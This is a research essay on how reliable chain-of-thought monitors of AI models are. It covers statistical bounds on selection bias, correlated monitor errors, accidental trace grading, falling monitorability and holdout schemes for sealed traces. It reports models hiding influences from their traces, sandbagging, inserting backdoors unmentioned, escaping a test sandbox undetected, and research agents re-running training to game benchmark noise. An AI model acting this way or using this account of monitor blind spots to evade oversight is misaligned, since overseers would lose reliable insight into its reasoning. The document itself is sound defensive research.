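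For the gravest harms, an argument about capabilities might justify a small δ. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning it wrote. If both claims held for every model that the available plans could produce, hidden catastrophic failures would be rare. But a model might underperform on purpose when tested without its trace. Comparing the pressure in tests of a monitor with the pressure applied to a model in training is also an open problem, according to Schulz.

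This bound applies Dwork and colleagues' general theorem to a situation they did not discuss. No one appears to have published a theorem of this kind about reasoning traces.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that the development process alone could in principle make a monitor less useful, but predicts that the effect will be minor in practice and that the safety benefits will outweigh it. This could be right if δ is tiny, or if people mostly respond to traces by removing the causes of misbehaviour. The bound can't settle the question because nobody has measured δ.

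### Bias in a labelled test

The theory supports stronger conclusions when labels are available. Suppose a developer has 10,000 independent scenarios in which misbehaviour is known to occur, and measures the share that the monitor misses. The developer chooses among models partly by this miss rate, then reports the rate for the chosen model. That figure will tend to be too low, because the developer was more likely to choose a model whose miss rate happened to be low on these particular scenarios.

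The Russo–Zou bound limits the average size of this bias to σ√(2I). For a miss rate measured on 10,000 scenarios, σ is at most 0.005. If the choice used 10 bits (6.9 nats) of information about the test, the average bias is at most 0.005 × √13.9 ≈ 0.019, so a measured miss rate of 5% could correspond, on average, to a true rate of up to 6.9%. With 1,000 bits, the limit is about 0.19, and the true rate could average up to 24%.

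These limits hold on average, and an individual project could do worse. Gallego proves a version that holds with high probability. If a search receives k bits of feedback from N independent test cases, then with a probability of at least 1 − β no candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

where B is the width of the range of possible scores. For a margin of 3 percentage points and 95% confidence, 10 bits of feedback require about 5,900 test cases and 1,000 bits require about 387,000.

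Gallego's own experiments had only about three measured configurations per task, and the model received detailed figures for every one after each attempt. Over ten rounds that could amount to 1,920 bits, for which the formula gives a margin about 15 times as wide as the whole range of scores, so the guarantee was worthless. Indeed, of 53 programs that ran faster on the measured configurations, 16 brought no real improvement on a reserved one. Nobody had told the models to cheat, but Gallego attributes 14 of these cases to tailoring to the measured configurations, and the other two to hardware limits. One program ran more than eight times as fast on the measured configurations by treating them specially, but slightly slower than the original on the reserved one.

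A matching result in the same paper shows that the margin has to grow roughly as √(k/N) if candidates can recognise individual test cases and behave differently on each. Programs can do this by reading their inputs, and models that recognise test scenarios might too, so the real bias may not be far below the limit.

A labelled test also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to label. In Duzan and Stickland's experiments, the monitor caught 62% of influences on everyday choices when the prompt told the model to act on the remark and hide it, but 16% when the remark was merely present. A test of only the first kind would have greatly overstated how often the monitor catches the second, however large and well protected the test was.

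### Monitors as a sample

If developers reuse the monitor, perhaps each monitor should be treated as a record. The population would then be all possible monitors, built from different models with different instructions and training data. A developer might use 20 of them and measure what share miss a certain fault in the final model, to estimate the share of all possible monitors that would miss it.

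The same formula applies, but with a sample of 20 instead of 10,000, σ rises to 0.11. Ten bits of feedback then allow an average bias of about 0.42. Half of all possible monitors might miss a fault that only two of the 20 monitors miss.

| Information used (bits) | 10,000 labelled scenarios | 20 independent monitors | One monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 points | 13 points | 59 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 42 points | No bound |
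| 100 | 5.9 points | No bound | No bound |
| 1,000 | 19 points | No bound | No bound |

The table assumes that the monitors are drawn independently from the population. This is a strong assumption, because developers deliberately pick monitors from a small number of available models, and those models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per item. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have predicted fewer than one. Kohli summarises the overlap with a standard formula for the effective number of judges:

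effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, 20 are equivalent to about 2.4, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2.6. As a rough guide, replacing 20 with 2.4 in the bias formula gives a limit of 38 points for a single bit and no limit for 10 bits.

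*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat less bleak result, in which ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so retraining the same monitor doesn't produce an independent one. The problem may also get worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

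Mixing monitors from different companies helps less than one might expect. If two monitors miss a fault with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, then both miss it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from about 0.36 to 0.26. If two monitors each miss 20% of faults, that reduction would lower the share both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. In the study, the rate of shared errors barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' activations and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

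These studies used general judging tasks, but the same pattern appears with traces. Duzan and Stickland ran five monitors on the same traces. On everyday choices, each monitor caught between 4% and 23% of the hidden influences. Counting an influence as caught if any monitor caught it, the five together caught 27%, compared with the 53% expected if their misses had been independent. On hard multiple-choice questions, where the answers to worked examples always fell in the same position, the five together caught 21%, compared with an expected 63%.

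Three of the five monitors used the same underlying model, so the group was not very diverse. But much of the overlap has a simpler explanation, which is that no monitor relying on the trace can find an influence the trace doesn't mention, so adding more such monitors won't help. A more independent check would have to use something else, such as the model's actions or activations.

### What the theory bounds

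| Quantity | Status | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| How often a given monitor flags a given model | Bounded | Independent scenarios, with fresh traces or limited queries |
| How often the monitor misses a labelled kind of misbehaviour | Bounded under added premises | A fixed population of independent scenarios, correct labels, and a limit on feedback from the test or on the choices people can make |
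| The chance that development ends in a hidden failure | Bounded under an added premise | A known δ for every available plan, and fewer than log₂(1/δ) bits of feedback |
| How many other monitors would miss the same fault | Bounded under an added premise | Monitors drawn independently, and many more than 20 unless there is almost no feedback |
| Misbehaviour that nobody has labelled and no available monitor flags | Not bounded | |
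| The effect of free reading followed by open-ended training choices | Not bounded | |

The last row describes ordinary practice at AI companies. With no bound there, the mathematics can't rule out that traces are becoming less informative, but this doesn't mean that they are. A developer who wants a guarantee has to restrict either what people learn from traces or what they can do in response.

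## Evidence on how much pressure a monitor withstands

The evidence below bears only indirectly on human-mediated pressure. It comes from accidental direct grading, repeated testing of outputs, and measurements of successive models. A direct test would compare two teams that train models over several rounds. Both teams would see the same outputs and test results, but only one would read traces or a monitor's reports. Researchers would then run both teams' final models in scenarios with known misbehaviour and measure how much of it a monitor misses.

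### A score for monitorability

OpenAI tracks monitorability with a score called g-mean², introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score is the share of bad runs that a monitor flags, multiplied by the share of good runs that it doesn't flag. The g-mean is the geometric mean of the two shares, so squaring it gives their product. Suppose a model relied on a planted hint in 100 runs and ignored it in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and 5 of the second scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

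| Case | Bad runs flagged | Good runs left alone | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor above | 80% | 95% | 0.76 |
| Same monitor, but the model mentions the hint half as often | 40% | 95% | 0.38 |
| Flags half of all runs at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Flags every run | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so OpenAI can compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, a high score doesn't mean that most flags are correct.

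OpenAI uses three kinds of tests. The first changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. The second checks whether the monitor can tell how the model solved a problem. The third checks whether the monitor can tell if the result has some property, such as cheating on an impossible coding task. The tests can detect simple models that researchers trained to obscure their reasoning. Longer reasoning traces are usually easier to monitor.

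Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that tests that change the prompt are vulnerable to noise. They run a model 30 times on each problem with the change and 30 times without it. If the model gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% without, the hint accounts for at most about two-thirds of the hinted answers, and the score allows for this. OpenAI originally kept every problem where the change seemed to have a positive effect. But a change with no effect will look positive by chance about half the time, and the monitor is then penalized for failing to detect an effect that doesn't exist.

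Keeping only large effects doesn't solve this, because chance has probably inflated the measured effect of a problem that passes the threshold. The researchers therefore use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether to keep a problem, and the other 12 to calculate its score. This is the same remedy as using fresh data for a second round of queries.

The correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. In a large reinforcement learning run, the score for detecting sandbagging had seemed to fall late in training. After the correction, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few to report a score. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging on those problems, so the monitor had little to detect.

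The effect of repairs is difficult to study because measuring what a monitor misses requires examples of misbehaviour, and a team that fixes every flaw it finds will have fewer and fewer examples.

### When graders read traces by accident

Developers have more than once computed rewards from traces by mistake. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to traces in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which predict which response people would prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

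Redwood Research describes two earlier incidents at Anthropic. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces had also been exposed to graders, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Anthropic does not know how much the 8% error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among runs with long traces, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls a modest but notable change in the ability to control traces. The error may explain the increase, but so may Mythos Preview's much greater overall capability. Separating the two explanations would require a second model trained without the error.

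A different test replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase. The model did no worse on mathematics problems, so in that domain it probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. The test can't show whether the model now omits things it would once have mentioned.

Anthropic also discloses a longer-running source of pressure. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

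OpenAI's case is better tested. The company built a system to detect direct grading, scanned its past training runs, and found that some graders had been reading traces. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed the findings before publication, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI offered three kinds of evidence that the damage was small:

- Access to traces made little measurable difference to the grader's scores. Graders with and without access disagreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly.
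- The monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score. It did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI graded traces on purpose. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidents had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI looked at did not change substantially.

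Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. It estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

### What a stable score can miss

The remaining concern is rare admissions. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a misaligned, power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the traces its grader reads. The grader lowers the reward when it sees this admission and otherwise ignores the trace. Out of a million attempts, the affected grader would score 15,000, and about 15 of those would mention the goal. Over a long enough run, the model might learn not to mention it.

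Neither of OpenAI's main tests would necessarily reveal this. A grader that changes its score once in a thousand attempts is hard to distinguish from one that never does, especially if small changes to its instructions have a larger effect. The monitorability score would stay the same if the model continued to mention hints, shortcuts and cheating as often as before, because it doesn't measure how often a model mentions its goals unprompted.

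Redwood Research puts the probability that the accidental grading suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similar admissions at roughly 3%. Even if it did, Redwood Research expects a trace would probably still show a harmful action while the model was planning it. Developers would lose early evidence that the model has bad aims. OpenAI's staff told Redwood Research that they thought the 0.1% scenario unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

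To judge how much weak pressure matters, Redwood Research uses a rough rule. Let N be the number of attempts and r the part of the reward's variation that comes from the trace, measured as a ratio of standard deviations. Then

equivalent number of attempts graded on the trace alone ≈ r × N

Each attempt changes the model in proportion to its advantage. If the trace contributes one ten-thousandth of the usual variation in reward, it has one ten-thousandth of the usual effect on the model, but many small effects in the same direction add up. At that ratio, 100 million attempts would change traces about as much as 10,000 attempts graded only on the trace.

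Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-5.4 Thinking trained on ten trillion tokens, the affected grader scored 1.5% of them, and access to the trace completely reversed the grader's verdict 1% of the time. The pressure would then be equivalent to 1.5 billion tokens of pure trace grading. OpenAI's measurements could not rule out a 1% effect. Redwood Research thinks even this small fraction of a frontier run may exceed the total training in almost all published research on how quickly such pressure damages traces.

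The rule should hold for the simplest training methods with small updates. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against it, but adds that teams at the leading companies probably know much more. Different properties of traces may also change at very different speeds. OpenAI's deliberate experiments looked at properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and rare admissions might disappear sooner or later than those properties change.

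People's decisions don't follow the linear rule. If a grader scores a million attempts and 15 contain troubling admissions, those 15 barely affect the average update, whereas an engineer who reads one of them may halt the run. OpenAI's results are therefore reassuring about weak pressure spread over many traces, but less reassuring about people reacting strongly to a few.

### When pressure on traces conflicts with the task

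The effect of pressure also depends on what it rewards. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* considers models trained with one reward for the output and another for the trace, and classifies each pair of rewards before training by how they interact.

Sometimes the rewards work together. Setting out the steps of a calculation helps the model get the right answer, so rewarding a trace for doing this reinforces a trace that is both useful and informative. The rewards conflict when the output reward favours something that the trace reward discourages the model from writing about. The model can then earn both rewards only by doing that thing without mentioning it in the trace.

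The researchers trained models on two tasks with various pairs of rewards. In one, the model had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state, while the monitor looked for reasoning about coins. In the other, the monitor looked for reasoning about adding a backdoor (a hidden way in) to a program. The classification predicted how training would affect monitorability.

The backdoor task shows why a conflict between the output reward and the trace reward is harmful. If the output reward favours a working backdoor and the trace reward penalises any discussion of one, the model gets the most reward by inserting backdoors without mentioning them in the trace. If the output reward stops favouring backdoors, the model loses no reward by dropping them, and the trace penalty then has little further effect on what it learns.

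The same reasoning supports repairing environments over rejecting models because of their traces. After a repair, the hack no longer earns reward, so there is no conflict. If a team leaves the flaw in place and keeps choosing checkpoints that don't discuss it, the output reward still favours the hack while the team favours silence about it. Most real projects contain both situations, because engineers repair the flaws they know about while exploiting the others still earns reward. The experiments used automatic rewards, though, so they don't show how strongly a few human choices would act in the second situation.

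### Agents that test hundreds of methods

AI agents are starting to make training choices themselves, and they can test far more ideas than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking.

Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and submit the result to a separate evaluator. The agent then received scores on three to five visible benchmarks but never saw the test questions. A shared forum and leaderboard let the agents build on one another's results.

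The overall score was based on how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark. For example, raising a score from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve. This discouraged them from doing very well on one benchmark while neglecting the others.

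Each problem also had a hidden benchmark that the agents were never told about. For all ten problems, the method with the best visible score beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Because the researchers then used the hidden results to choose among the leading methods, they checked the chosen methods again with Petri, an automated audit that generates new scenarios. The chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison.

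These results are much better than the worst case would suggest. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent team tests 150 methods and sees four two-digit scores for each, or about 4,000 bits of feedback. Each benchmark has about 200 questions, or 800 for all four. With those figures, Gallego's high-probability bound allows an error larger than the whole range of scores, so it guarantees nothing. But the improvements also showed up on tests the agents had never seen.

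Chen and colleagues note that the winning score was biased upwards because it was the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score were a plain average over 800 questions, the best would look up to about 4.7 percentage points better than it was. Some agents exploited this noise. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only these re-runs succeeded, and none became a reported result. The count includes only the cheating that a monitor found, partly by reading the agents' traces.

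A less obvious side effect appeared in the tests of general ability. The evaluator rejected a method only if a score had clearly fallen, which at these sample sizes meant by roughly 11 to 13 points. In all ten winning models, the score for following instructions fell by too little for the check to detect, though in five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if there were no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The search had probably favoured methods whose side effects were too small for the check to detect. A monitor's blind spot would grow in the same way.

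The variety of visible tests also mattered. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Developers who judge every model with the same monitor may face the same problem.

Agents would speed up human-mediated pressure and somewhat reduce the human role in it. A team of people testing one idea a week would need almost three years to test 150. Sharing results also seems to help the agents considerably. In a single comparison on flattery, cutting off their access to the forum reduced the share of the gap they closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. A developer would therefore have a reason to give such agents as large a feedback record as possible, including traces.

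The experiment doesn't show what would happen then, because the benchmarks mostly judged outputs and the agents were not optimising against a trace monitor. A similar set-up could provide the missing test of human-mediated pressure, with agents in place of people. One group would see reports from a trace monitor, another would see only outputs, and a hidden set of known faults would show which group's models were harder to monitor. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour each, so a group of five would cost under $1,000 for 48 hours, not counting the graphics processors.

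### Why reused test sets have held up

Machine learning has a longer record of repeated testing on the same data. By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, far more often than the standard guarantees cover. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues examined the effect of this reuse by building new test sets with the original procedures.

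Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each gain on the old images came with an even larger gain on the new ones. If years of reuse had led researchers to overfit to the old images, the newest models should have lost much of their advantage. The study attributes the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

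In the same year, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs and colleagues, examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors can submit many entries and see their scores on one part of the test data, while the organisers keep another part for the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that people's attempts resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) showed that ImageNet models agree in their predictions much more often than their accuracy alone would imply. Testing a thousand similar models is less likely to produce a misleadingly high score by chance than testing a thousand unrelated ones. Competitors also usually see only an overall score, and trying to build a better classifier has generally raised it more effectively than exploiting noise.

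Results are less reassuring when competitors can choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard deviations too high. Detailed feedback on very few cases can be even worse, as in Gallego's experiments.

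Trace monitoring resembles the reassuring cases in some respects. Successive models from one company have much in common, and most engineers are trying to fix problems rather than fool their monitor. But traces reveal more than scores do. The similarity between models also helps less here, because it limits how well a project can fit the noise in a test set but doesn't correct a fault that all the models share and the monitor misses.

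The main difference from ImageNet is that a new set of traces, judged by the same monitor, cannot expose that monitor's blind spot. People had checked ImageNet's labels, so a new set of labelled images could expose overfitting. The history of test sets is therefore good evidence that developers can trust a labelled test for longer than the worst-case theorems suggest, but weak evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has labelled.

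### Other reasons monitorability is falling

Monitorability has declined in recent models, but several changes other than optimization pressure could explain this. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on how well they could follow instructions about the content or style of their traces. The leading models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, and often detected their failure but could not correct it. This was encouraging for monitoring, because a model that can't control its trace will have trouble hiding anything in it.

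Later that year, the documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. According to the commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability rather than to the model's architecture or direct pressure on its traces. The commentary questions this explanation and argues that OpenAI is playing down the loss.

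The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in models from more than one company. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. The outlet also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

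Monitors that read only actions also miss misbehavior. In the institute's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine a model, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

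OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures models' ability to solve problems without a trace and to control what a trace contains, and describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a trace, and some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

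Experiments with smaller models support parts of this account. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that an open model trained to write its reasoning in requested personas also got better at controlling it in other ways, such as avoiding particular words. Better control could reduce monitorability, even though nobody had trained the model to evade a monitor.

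The evidence on architecture is mixed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times, which allows more computation between written words. When the prompt told one small model to conceal a decisive factor, doubling the number of passes from four to eight cut its monitorability from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science problems. The effects on other tasks were weaker or different, and looped models were not substantially less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

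Even a model that needs its trace may leave out something important, so necessity is a weaker safeguard than it first appears. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), models made medical diagnoses that they could not make without writing out their reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced the answer, but the traces almost never mentioned it. The study found failures of this kind in four open models.

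These trends make it very hard to detect human-mediated pressure by comparing one generation of models with the next. If monitorability falls between two releases, the reason may be that the new model has less need to write things down. The causes can also reinforce one another, because selection by developers can act only on differences between traces, and a model with more control over its trace has more ways to do the same thing while revealing less. The same habits of patching and choosing checkpoints could therefore do more damage in 2027 than in 2025.

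### Restoring what traces have lost

Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* trains a model to include as much information as possible about its output in its trace, so that a reader can better predict what the model will do. The researchers first made traces less informative by rewarding shorter traces, by penalising what a monitor flagged, and by training on documents that led the model to conceal things. Their method substantially restored monitorability in all three cases.

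The training also improved models that nobody had deliberately degraded. On three safety benchmarks, trace monitors and probes both predicted the models' behaviour better. The traces also contained more reasoning that affected the answer, which suggests that the training did more than add a description of the output.

If this works in the largest models, developers could tolerate more pressure on traces, because some of the loss would be reversible. But the method restores information about what a model does, so an intention that doesn't affect the output during this training might stay hidden. Rare admissions of the kind that worried Redwood Research could easily involve such intentions.

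The method also trains on traces, though with the opposite aim from rewarding them for looking harmless. To check whether monitorability has really returned, a developer would therefore need known examples of misbehaviour that were not used in the repair.

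## Limited queries, noise and coarse answers

A developer can seal some traces and let people query them only through a program that controls the answers. Computer scientists have designed several such programs to protect test data in machine learning competitions and scientific research. To apply them to traces, we can again treat test scenarios as the records and each candidate model as a query. The programs differ in how much they reveal, and so in how much they help an engineer fix a problem.

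### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for an analyst with two samples from the same population. The analyst can study one sample freely but can learn about the other only by asking Thresholdout for averages.

1. For each question, the program calculates the average on both samples.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the open average. It adds a little noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't work out exactly how close the two were.
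3. If they differ by more, it returns the sealed average with noise added, and deducts one unit from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

As long as the samples agree, the analyst learns little more than that they agree. The budget therefore limits how often the analyst can overfit, but the analyst can ask far more questions than that. With high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the population average. This guarantee assumes that the records are independent and that the analyst learns about the sealed sample only through these answers.

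The proof by Dwork and colleagues requires about 1.1 million sealed records for 20 questions, a tolerance of 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Their experiment used only 10,000, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both samples and combined them into a classifier. With an ordinary sealed sample, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared. A second experiment included 20 attributes that really did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so they are evidence that the method can work even when its guarantee doesn't apply.

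For traces, a developer could split its scenarios at random, let engineers read the traces from one half, and let only the monitor read the rest. Engineers would ask for each candidate's flag rate. From a correction based on the sealed half, they would learn that they had fitted their training to the open scenarios, but not which sealed traces made the difference.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, address the narrower problem of keeping each team's best score accurate on a competition's leaderboard. The Ladder compares each new submission's error rate on the hidden test data with the team's best so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best.

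The Ladder estimates only the error rate of the best submission so far, which is how it avoids the limit near n² queries. With high probability, the gap between the published figure and the true rate is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n hidden records. The proof counts the bits needed to describe the published scores. With a margin of 5 points, the score can improve at most about 20 times, so a short list of the improvements describes everything the team has learned, however many submissions it made.

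Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against the majority-vote attack, using 4,000 hidden labels and a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. A leaderboard that published scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, soon showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected by chance. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a real contest. In the top ten, only places five to eight changed order, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is mild evidence that the Ladder keeps a leaderboard useful, but the contest had little overfitting to prevent.

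*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the guarantee with a randomised version whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). For 10,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is about 2.5 percentage points instead of 4.6.

If a safety team uses the Ladder to report flag rates, it could miss a sudden deterioration, because the Ladder repeats the old best figure even when a new candidate is much worse than the last one. This doesn't matter in a competition, but for a safety team the deterioration may be the most important thing to know. The team could run a second Ladder in the opposite direction to report new worst results, but that would leak more information.

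### Pass/fail answers and the Generic Holdout

An even coarser answer reveals only whether a candidate passed. Nakkiran and Błasiok propose this in *The Generic Holdout* for scientists who want to find one or a few true hypotheses.

1. Collect independent records and split them into an exploration set and a sealed set.
2. Never look at the sealed set directly.
3. Explore the other set in any way and form a hypothesis.
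4. Run a test of the hypothesis on the sealed set and reveal only whether it passed.
5. Repeat until a small number of hypotheses, k, have passed.

Suppose a false hypothesis chosen in advance passes with probability at most p. If the scientist tests up to s hypotheses and stops after k passes, the chance of accepting any false one is at most s^k × p. For k = 1 this is s × p, which is the Bonferroni bound for a list of hypotheses fixed in advance.

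Nakkiran and Błasiok explain the match with a thought experiment. A scientist could write the entire list of hypotheses before testing any of them, by pretending that each one had failed and thinking of the next. The scientist would learn nothing new from real failures, and testing stops at the first hypothesis that passes. Writing the list in advance would usually be too much work, because most of it would turn out to be unnecessary.

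The same bound holds if the process instead stops after k failures, which suits a project where most tests pass. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate is essentially this version. The budget should count whichever answer is rarer. Thresholdout uses up its budget when the analyst overfits, so a team that often overfits would exhaust it quickly. The Generic Holdout can reject a very large number of bad ideas before it accepts a good one.

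### Budgets that people can get around

Kaggle relied mainly on limiting how often competitors could submit. Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, in *The Everlasting Database*, consider such limits nearly impossible to enforce, because users can open extra accounts, work in groups and learn one another's answers. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder needs about M times as much data for the same accuracy if a participant holds M accounts. Ten teams at one company that share their results would be in a similar position to one participant with ten accounts.

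Woodworth and colleagues propose charging for questions. Their program answers from one dataset until a question shows signs of overfitting or the number of questions reaches a limit. It then buys a dataset three times as large and releases the old one publicly. Each question carries a small fee that falls over time, and anyone whose question causes an early replacement also pays for the new data. Someone who asks M questions fixed in advance pays a total that grows with log M, while someone who adapts questions to earlier answers pays at most about √M.

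A developer could require teams to give up computing time or write new scenarios in exchange for queries. Replacing overused scenarios is sensible, but the requirement seems a bad idea for safety questions because it discourages teams from checking whether their models misbehave.

Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, mentions a company's internal benchmark as a natural use for these methods, and calls attempts to limit what data scientists do in practice "ill-fated". A company has more control over its staff than a website has over its users. It can log every question and keep the sealed traces on a separate system. But it can't easily stop an engineer from telling a colleague what an answer was, so it is safest to count the whole company as one analyst.

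### Twenty questions to a sealed pool

Suppose a developer has 20,000 independent scenarios that tempt a coding model to cheat, and splits them at random into an open half and a sealed half. Each candidate model runs once on every scenario. Anyone may read the 10,000 traces from the open half, but only the monitor sees the 10,000 from the sealed half. A candidate passes if the monitor flags at most 10% of its sealed traces, and the team may ask about up to 20 candidates.

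The table follows five candidates under three rules. The Ladder has a margin of 5 points. Thresholdout has a threshold of 4 points. It rounds its corrections to the nearest 5 points instead of adding noise, to make the leakage easy to count. Dwork and colleagues describe a variant of this kind.

| Candidate | Open flag rate | Sealed flag rate (hidden) | Pass/fail | Ladder | Thresholdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
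| 1 | 31% | 32% | Fail | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | 23% | 24% | Fail | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 33% | 34% | Fail | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 12% | 19% | Fail | 20% | 20%, one unit spent |
| 5 | 8% | 9% | Pass | 10% | 8% |

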